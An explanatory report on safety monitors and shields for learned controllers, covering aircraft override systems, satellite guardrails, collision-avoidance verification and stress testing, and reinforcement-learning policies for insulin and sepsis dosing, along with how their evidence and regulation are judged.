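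A safety trip ends the experiment, so Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler override on the same aircraft. Their system, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

The system simulates the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and $h$ is the smallest safety margin during that turn. The backup's weight in the command, $\lambda$, is close to 0 when $h$ is large, so the pilot flies freely, and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe set, where the backup has full control. The setting $\beta$ determines how early the backup gains influence. If the pilot asks for 0 g, the backup asks for 1 g and $\lambda$ is 0.8, the command is 0.8 g.

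In September 2024 a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and Guardrails passed all 14 test points over five flights. The system kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in one test and outside a forbidden area in others. The measured g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the real control surfaces respond in a more complicated way than in the model. Near the altitude limits the jet bobbed as the balance between pilot and backup shifted, and Guardrails began to intervene well above the floor.

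The safety proof covers a simplified model of the jet as a point mass, with no wind and no equation for airspeed. In some tests, the jet lost speed rapidly. The researchers suggest that limits on pitch and angle of attack could prevent this.

These flights tested the override with a human in place of the unverified controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) passed the commands of a controller trained by reinforcement learning through a related filter, but in a simulation of the X-62A. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School put another company's agent on the real aircraft and, in the same programme, tested "enhanced safety rules" for autonomous vehicles. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* gives no results for the rules.

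Much of the safety in such tests comes from the test conditions. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for an earlier proposal, restricted a neural controller to daylight, planned scenarios and formations of two aircraft. A human pilot would fly to and from the test range and be ready to take over at any time.

### Learned controllers for satellites

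Satellites have long had a crude form of runtime assurance called safe mode. After a fault, the satellite turns its solar panels to the Sun and tries to contact the ground, which protects it but stops its work. The Air Force Research Laboratory's STARS programme tried to keep satellites working instead. It trained neural networks by reinforcement learning to inspect another spacecraft and passed the networks' outputs through a filter that enforces 14 constraints, including limits on separation, speed, temperature and battery charge.

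One constraint is that the satellite must not drift into the other spacecraft if it loses power. This makes doing nothing a safe backup, at least for a while. Most of the constraints fit into a barrier-function filter, but a limit on total fuel does not, so the programme used a switching rule for fuel.

STARS tested its controllers in simulation and in a laboratory where drones imitate satellites. In a later test in orbit, a neural network controlled where a small satellite pointed a sensor, which had to face at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. Before the flight, Hobbs and colleagues ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight with the attitude-control hardware. The processor tests revealed a mistake in the calculation of pointing commands and showed that the commands came too often for the satellite to settle between turns.

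In orbit, the network kept the sensor away from the Sun, but this meant pointing more than 30 degrees from its target after about 1,250 seconds. A *watchdog*, a statistical model that uses the network's internal activity as input, began predicting this decline at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes ahead. It only predicts performance and does not override anything. The researchers left the analysis of the guardrails to later work, so the published flight results are evidence about the network and the watchdog, but not about a runtime override.

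### ACAS X, a policy computed in advance

Airliners carry a system that warns pilots of a collision with another aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The older version, TCAS, uses hand-written rules and assumes that both aircraft continue in a straight line. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a policy computed from a Markov decision process (Katz, Moss and colleagues, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025).

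For vertical advice, the state consists of the difference in height, the two climb rates, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft meet horizontally. The transition model includes random accelerations by the other aircraft and a random delay before the pilot responds. A collision has a very high cost, and each piece of advice, or change of advice, has a small one. A computer works backwards from the moment of a possible collision to find the expected cost of each action:

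$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The aircraft stores the results in a table. Because its sensors are imperfect, it averages each action's penalty over the states it might be in, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the action with the lowest average.

If the penalty were 10,000 for a collision and 1 for an advisory, the system would issue an advisory only if doing so lowered the chance of a collision by more than 1 in 10,000. The policy therefore allows a small risk to avoid unnecessary alerts, which a worst-case shield would not. When the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude but still some distance away, the policy may delay an advisory because it is not yet clear which aircraft will pass above the other.

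Computing the policy involves no trial and error because the designers supply the transition probabilities. Katz and colleagues mention deep reinforcement learning as an alternative that needs no table, but warn that it is often brittle.

### Proofs about the neural-network version

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, also gives advice about turns. An early table for these turns took up more than 2 gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it in under 3 megabytes. The networks then needed separate checks because they can differ from the table between the points used in training.

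In 2017 a Stanford team did this with a program called Reluplex. Each of the 300 neurons in such a network outputs either zero or its input, so the network is a linear formula once we know which neurons are on. There are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, but Reluplex can rule out most of them without checking each one. It searches a whole region of inputs for one that produces forbidden advice, and if none exists, the property is proved. For example, it proved that a network advises a strong right turn whenever an intruder is close and approaching from the left, within stated ranges. It also found an input that violated another expected property.

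These proofs concern single pieces of advice, but a sequence of individually reasonable turns can still end in a collision. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed whole encounters, assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder that flies straight. Even under these favourable conditions, the early networks allowed a collision in some encounters. This result applies to that research prototype, not to the tables in the official standards.

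The STARS programme contributed to a proof about whole trajectories in a simple two-dimensional docking task. The proof showed that a network would eventually dock from any start within a bounded region, and never at an unsafe speed. Hobbs and colleagues say that such proofs still work only for systems with simple dynamics and few inputs and actions.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

*Adaptive stress testing* treats the search for failures as a reinforcement learning problem. The adversary controls everything random in a simulator, such as sensor noise, pilot delays and the other aircraft's manoeuvres. It looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances $x_1, \dots, x_T$ that ends in a failure:

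$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T} \sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to a failure}$$

Suppose one near-collision requires a pilot delay that occurs once in 20 encounters and a sudden descent that occurs once in 50, while another requires a single sensor error that occurs once in 5,000. If the delay and the descent are independent, they occur together once in 1,000 encounters, so the search ranks the first near-collision higher. An adversary that only maximised damage might return the second.

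Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 and applied it to a prototype of ACAS X. Until the adversary causes a failure, it is guided by a penalty that grows with the distance by which the aircraft miss each other. The search found near-collisions more efficiently than random simulation, and the ones it found were more probable. Engineers can use such cases to decide what to fix first. However, the method does not give a failure rate, because it reports individual sequences instead of adding up the probabilities of all of them. Its results also depend on the simulator's probabilities. The satellite team used the method on its network before the launch.

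### What regulators accept

ACAS X is an international standard, which shows that aviation authorities can accept a computer-optimised policy. The policy is a fixed table, which its designers tested in flight and in simulated encounters based on nine months of radar data from across the United States.

The rules for learned components in general are unfinished. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, describe the European and US regulators' documents as concept papers and roadmaps, and the joint standard by the engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE as still in development. In their reading, all of these place a learned component behind an independently designed monitor with hard limits and human supervision. They work for a company that builds such systems, so they have an interest in that reading.

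The European agency's 2024 concept paper covered supervised and unsupervised learning completed before the system enters service, and left reinforcement learning for later guidance. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use, and addresses learned AI first. The SAE and EUROCAE group has also concentrated on models trained before installation. A frozen network therefore has a possible route to approval, particularly in an advisory role, but a controller that learns in flight does not yet have one.

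A network that changes after testing is no longer the controller that was tested. Hobbs and colleagues expect spacecraft to move first to retraining on the ground with periodic updates, and perhaps later to training on board. Training on board would leave little chance to test a new policy before it acts, so safety would depend heavily on watchdogs and guardrails.

### How far a monitor can carry the safety case

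As with the traffic-light circuit, engineers can certify a small monitor and backup instead of a large network, but the monitor still has to be correct. NASA writes monitors in a language called Copilot, and a compiler turns them into C code. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, built a tool that proves that the code does what the monitor's description requires. It uncovered several bugs in Copilot, including memory errors and a function that returned 1 where it should have returned 0. The tool can't check whether the description itself is right, so the proof will still succeed if an engineer enters the wrong minimum altitude.

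False alarms are a bigger problem when the danger is rare. Jet airliners fly about 75 million hours a year and have roughly one mid-air collision per 650 million hours, according to Katz and colleagues. Simulations suggest that the collision-avoidance system TCAS cuts the risk by a factor of about 62 when both aircraft have it and their pilots obey it, so without it there might be roughly seven collisions a year. A monitor with one false alarm per 10,000 hours would produce 7,500 a year, or about a thousand for each of those collisions. TCAS has issued many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace. If a monitor only advises, pilots may stop trusting it. If it takes control, each false alarm causes an unplanned manoeuvre that may create a new danger.

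Failures that affect both the controller and the monitor weaken the safety case more, as they would with Mobileye's parallel sensing systems. Suppose a learned controller does something dangerous once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one such event in 1,000. If these failures were independent, they would coincide once in 10 million hours. If 1% of the controller's failures come from a faulty sensor that also blinds the monitor, the two fail together about eleven times as often. For comparison, the usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners is one in a billion hours. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a terrain map, so errors in that data would also affect a network that used it to navigate.

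Finally, some situations have no safe backup. At 200 metres per second and a bank angle of 60 degrees, the level turn that Guardrails uses would have a radius of about 2.4 kilometres, so a jet in a narrow valley could not complete it. In the last seconds before some collisions, neither climbing nor descending helps, and ACAS X gives no advice. The version of Auto GCAS that also avoids other aircraft needs their positions. AFRL considered that version's algorithms ready for service but lacked a suitable data link to supply this information.

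Landing is harder still, because the aircraft has to approach the ground that the monitor normally keeps it away from. On most of the approach the backup can climb away and try again, but only with engine power and enough speed. A jet that loses its engines just after take-off has too little height to turn back and no power to climb. In such phases the monitor may detect the danger but have nothing safe to switch to, so the safety case has to depend on the controller that is already flying.

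## Reinforcement learning for insulin dosing and intensive care

Doctors often have no safe backup, like the pilot of a jet that loses its engines just after take-off. A patient in septic shock can die from too little of a drug as well as from too much, so withholding treatment is not a safe default. No model of the body is as exact as the laws of motion are for a car, and a dose that helps one patient may harm another. An agent also can't learn by trying out doses on patients, so researchers train dosing policies on simulated patients, as in diabetes, or on hospital records, as in sepsis.

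### Trained on one patient, tested on nine

Insulin lowers blood glucose. People with type 1 diabetes make almost none, and people with type 2 respond to it poorly. Too much insulin can make glucose dangerously low within hours, while high glucose usually causes harm more slowly. The usual target range for glucose is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tests whether policies trained with a limit on the average safety penalty stay safe on new patients. Every five minutes, the agent receives a glucose sensor reading and 13 other quantities, such as the insulin still active in the body and the time until the next meal, but not the patient's sensitivity to insulin. It then recommends an insulin dose, food, both or neither.

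The virtual patients were children, adolescents or adults, and had type 1 diabetes with a pump, type 2 with a pump, or type 2 without a pump. In each of these nine groups, the researchers trained eight constrained algorithms on a single patient for 5 million steps, or about 48 years of simulated time. They then tested each policy on nine other patients for seven days.

Seven of the algorithms kept glucose in range 83% to 89% of the time on the training patients but only 74% to 78% of the time on other patients, a drop of 8 to 13 percentage points, or two to three hours a day. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, kept glucose in range only 37% of the time on its own training patients, so its problem was poor training.

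Kwon and colleagues used one training patient per group to simulate a shortage of data. Training on many virtual patients, or against an adversary that chooses the patient's insulin sensitivity, might narrow the gap. Their benchmark includes neither method, and they note that earlier studies of both mostly measured reward, not whether safety limits still held.

Worst-case training would have a drawback here too. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 20 mg/dL in one patient and by 60 in another, and both start at 250. Three units would bring the more sensitive patient down to 70, the bottom of the target range, but leave the other at 190, which is still too high. A policy that can't distinguish between the two patients must either undertreat the less sensitive one or risk lowering the other's glucose too far.

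### A shield that forecasts glucose

Kwon and colleagues instead added a shield that adapts to the patient. Its predictor is a neural network that has learned several patterns of glucose change. It uses the patient's recent data to decide how to mix them, then forecasts the next two hours. The shield's response depends on the current reading:

1. Below 60 mg/dL, it pushes the agent towards 15 grams of carbohydrate and away from any insulin, without using a forecast.
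2. From 60 up to 80, it makes no forecast and leaves the choice largely to the policy. Small forecasting errors in this band had made the shield recommend sugar again and again.
3. At 80 or above, it takes the policy's most probable insulin doses, pairs each with every meal size and forecasts the result. It flags a pair if glucose would fall below 80 or rise above a threshold set somewhat under 180.
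4. It makes the flagged actions less likely. If it flags nothing, it makes no change on the basis of the forecast.

A separate rule discourages all but the two lowest dose levels when the reading is between 70 and 180.

The forecast is therefore switched off when the patient is close to danger. At a glucose reading of 75 and falling, a warning about the next half hour would be valuable. This gap is less serious in the simulator, which rejects insulin doses when glucose is below 70 and always lets the patient eat at that level, but a real patient may be asleep and unable to eat.

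The penalties are also soft. The shield subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of a flagged action's probability, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If the policy would choose a dangerous dose with probability 90% and a safe one with probability 10%, a penalty of 5 multiplies the dangerous dose's probability by $e^{-5}$, or 0.0067, which leaves it at 5.7% after rescaling. A penalty of 10 reduces it to 0.04%. If the shield flags both doses, equal penalties leave their probabilities relative to each other unchanged, and any doses it did not check become relatively more likely.

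### Better control, with exceptions

The shield increased time in range most in type 2 diabetes with a pump, by 14 percentage points for PPO-Lag (proximal policy optimisation with an adjustable penalty for unsafe behaviour) and 13.5 points for CPO. In type 1 diabetes, time in range rose by 3 to 8 points for six of the eight algorithms and fell by less than a point for the other two.

In type 2 diabetes without a pump, time in range increased somewhat with every algorithm, but glucose swings also grew with three of them. With PPO-Lag, the standard deviation of glucose rose from about 29% to 33% of the mean. Kwon and colleagues think the emergency carbohydrates, which raise glucose suddenly, are the likely cause.

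Averaged over all three forms of diabetes, the gains were 1 to 9 points, even though this comparison used the penalty that worked best for each algorithm. When patients followed only half of the recommendations, the gains were 2 to 5 points.

The researchers also tested a fixed-rule shield modelled on the safety features of commercial pumps. It forces the patient to eat when glucose is below 70, blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, and forces an insulin dose when glucose is above 250, unless plenty of insulin is still active. The table shows results for type 1 diabetes, in per cent.

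| Policy and shield | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag, none | 78.7 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| PPO-Lag, fixed rules | 73.2 | 3.5 | 14.2 |
| PPO-Lag, forecast | 85.8 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| CPO, none | 81.7 | 12.4 | 0.3 |
| CPO, fixed rules | 82.7 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| CPO, forecast | 86.9 | 5.5 | 0.2 |

The fixed rules often made overall control worse, because a forced dose could push glucose too low, which triggered a forced meal, which pushed it too high again. But the rules prevented more low-glucose events than the forecasting shield did, and low glucose is the more urgent danger. A designer who cares mainly about that danger might still prefer the fixed rules for CPO. The fixed rules also did better in some cases where the underlying policy was very poor, because the forecasting shield can only adjust what the policy proposes.

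### What the theorem assumes

The theorem behind the forecasting shield concerns low glucose. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the forecast is never more than $\varepsilon$ too high during the next two hours. If the shield permits an action only when the forecast stays at or above $70+\varepsilon$, then

$$\Pr(\text{true glucose stays at or above } 70) \ge 1-\alpha$$

With $\varepsilon = 10$, the forecast is at most 10 too high. It stays at 80 or above, so the true value is at least 70.

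Safety then depends on how often the forecast is more than 10 mg/dL too high. Kwon and colleagues chose this margin because it is about twice the predictor's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL in their main accuracy test. But across nine patient groups, the average error ranged from 8 to 30 mg/dL and exceeded 10 in five of them. It was largest for children with type 1 diabetes. With an error of 30, the true value may be 55 when the forecast is 85.

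These averages don't give $\alpha$ directly, because they include forecasts that were too low, while the theorem depends only on the worst overestimate in two hours. That overestimate will often be larger than the average error. Kwon and colleagues report no value for $\alpha$, and they don't say whether the predictor's training data left out the test patients. The theorem therefore assumes reliable forecasts for the patients whose differences made the shield necessary.

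It also covers only one action at a time. If $\alpha$ were 1% and the two-hour periods were independent, the chance of at least one violation in a week would be $1 - 0.99^{84}$, or 57%. Errors can also add up when the shield checks many doses at once. Because the penalties are soft, the agent may still take an action the shield has flagged.

### Learning from the records of past patients

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat the resulting fall in blood pressure with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but the best doses for a given patient are uncertain. The AI Clinician, a 2018 system, learned a dosing policy from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the system divided each stay into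 four-hour blocks and assigned the patient's condition in each block to one of 750 states. It chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* reports that mortality was lower among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the system would have recommended. This doesn't show that the doses saved them, because the sickest patients are treated differently for reasons that the record only partly captures, as *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out.

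Suppose 900 mildly ill patients receive a low dose and 10% of them die, while 100 severely ill patients receive a high dose and 50% die. If the records don't show how ill each patient was, the low dose seems to cut mortality from 50% to 10%, even if the dose makes no difference. An agent trained on these records would learn to give everyone the low dose. This problem is called *confounding*, and collecting more records of the same kind doesn't remove it.

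Designing the reward is also difficult. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, note that the outcomes that matter to patients are rare, delayed and hard to specify. *Position* (2024), a critical reassessment of such treatment policies, reports more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis data, in which choosing treatments at random sometimes scored better than reinforcement learning, depending on the reward and the evaluation method.

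### Off-policy evaluation

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would perform from records of decisions made by others. One common method is a form of the importance sampling used in driving tests. Each patient $i$ gets a weight that compares how likely the new policy $\pi$ and the doctors' own behaviour $\mu$ were to produce the recorded treatments:

$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

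Here $G_i$ is the patient's recorded return and $\hat V$ is the estimated value of the new policy. The estimate gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the policy would have chosen.

As in the driving tests, weights multiplied over many steps can vary enormously. The standard sepsis records have up to 18 four-hour steps, according to *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026). Suppose the new policy always recommends the same dose, and doctors gave that dose 80% of the time. Each step where the doctor gave that dose multiplies the patient's weight by 1/0.8, and any other dose reduces it to zero. Over 18 steps, only $0.8^{18}$, or 1.8%, of patients match the policy every time, so 18 patients out of 1,000 determine the estimate. One more death among them raises the estimated mortality by almost 6 percentage points. If doctors agree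 with the policy only half the time, about one patient in 262,000 is expected to match at every step.

A policy that gives every dose some probability avoids the zeros, but a few patients may still dominate. The *effective sample size* measures this:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of patients if all the weights are the same. If one patient out of 1,000 has a weight of 1,000 and the others each have a weight of 1, it is only about 4.

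*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) shows this happening with real data, in an evaluation of a policy for preventing blood clots after a stroke. The data covered 44,894 patients, but the effective sample size was only about 94, or 0.2%, compared with a commonly recommended minimum of 10%. The largest weight was close to a quadrillion ($10^{15}$).

Researchers often cap the weights, which reduces the variance but biases the result. Even with a cap, the weights may be large. For example, the formula in *EHR-MPC* (2026), a system for sepsis treatment, limits the ratio at each step to 10, so the product of these ratios can reach 1,000 after three steps.

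Another approach, *fitted Q evaluation*, trains a model to predict the policy's return. If the same model both chose the treatments and evaluated them, its errors would inflate the estimated return. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) therefore trains separate models for the evaluation. Using separate models doesn't help with confounding, because they all learn from the same records.

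### When to start vasopressin

The most prominent recent study applied these methods to the decision of when to start vasopressin in septic shock. Patients usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors may later add vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals to train a policy for deciding each hour whether to start vasopressin. The main test used records of 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

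The policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of these patients, compared with the 31% who received it, and usually while they were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. Its estimated return was higher than the doctors'. When treatment in a given hour matched the policy, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients.

Several results make this less convincing:

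- A hidden factor linked to both matching the policy and the risk of death could explain the whole association if each link were a factor of about 1.5. More attentive care might be such a factor.
- The association was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps, gave the parts of the reward equal weights, or lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95.
- Among patients for whom both the policy and the doctors chose vasopressin, only 14% received it in the hour the policy recommended.

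The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review by intensive-care doctors, adds that the training method could select actions that no doctor had taken in a similar situation, without penalty. It also criticises the reward, which gives 1 point for each hour of survival and deducts 20 for death. Without the smaller rewards, a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours scores 24, the same as one who dies there after 44 hours. Importance sampling gives most weight to patients whose treatment matched the policy's choices, and these are probably the clear-cut cases.

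Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before doctors use the policy at the bedside. Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis showed no significant reduction in mortality, but they did not test this rule for when to start the drug.

### Safety limits and doctors' overrides

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazardous decisions for the AI Clinician, such as giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure, or giving the maximum dose of vasopressor when blood pressure is already high. They then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision.

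Doctors had made these decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 recorded moments (2.2%). The original policy recommended them 20,079 times and the retrained one 18,929 times (1.9%), so the penalty removed only about 6% of the original policy's hazardous recommendations. A shield that forbade all four decisions would remove all of these recommendations, and checking the definitions would take only a few comparisons.

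These definitions of hazardous decisions may be too crude to use as hard limits. When blood pressure was very low, doctors gave no drug and little fluid in 54% of cases. These patients were often less ill in other respects. Either the doctors were wrong more than half the time, or the rule counts some reasonable decisions as hazardous. Some patients with brain injuries also need high blood pressure. A hard limit would need exceptions, and the records may not contain the information to apply them.

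In practice, the doctor acts as the shield. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 38 doctors in a mock intensive-care ward with a mannequin as the patient. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made some unsafe. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations (92% including cases in which they asked for senior help) and 29% of the safe ones. The unsafe doses were extreme, so doctors would probably miss subtler mistakes more often.

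AI advice tends to be worst where doctors most need it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that ranks sepsis treatments by predicted mortality and does not use reinforcement learning. The system scored higher than the doctors overall when evaluated by importance sampling on 6,928 patients, but its advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, such as patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems.

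The researchers then gave 228 doctors complex cases to treat. Doctors who saw a single recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56% of the time, compared with 47% for doctors without advice, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the doctors had always followed the advice, the figure would have been 32%. Many improved on a poor recommendation by choosing a slightly different dose. The doctors were about as likely to adopt bad recommendations as good ones.

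### Device rules and bedside trials

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* argues that a policy needs stronger evidence the more immediate and irreversible its actions are. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 similarly classifies software that informs treatment decisions by the worst harm a wrong decision could cause. The highest class covers death and irreversible damage, and an independent *notified body* must assess software in this class before it goes on sale.

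In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device, provided that they can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A neural network may not qualify if professionals can't tell why it recommends a dose. Software that directly controls an insulin pump is not exempt. A 2022 law lets regulators approve a plan for future changes together with the device, which could allow a manufacturer to retrain a policy within agreed limits without a new application each time.

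The first trials of learned dosing in patients have used it for decision support. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Jafar and colleagues that reports both simulated and clinical results for a reinforcement learning system for people who inject insulin several times a day.

The developers of the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis, first ran it in "shadow mode", showing its recommendations to off-duty doctors who were not treating the patients. Next, according to its registration, Imperial College London's planned *AI Clinician XP2* study would run the system in real time at the bedside in four British intensive-care units. The study is listed as not yet enrolling and would have 64 participants, including the doctors who evaluate the system. It excludes patients whose doctors have already decided to limit treatment, and those unlikely to survive 24 hours. It is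 meant to test whether the system can work on a busy ward, and a later randomised trial would test whether patients do better.
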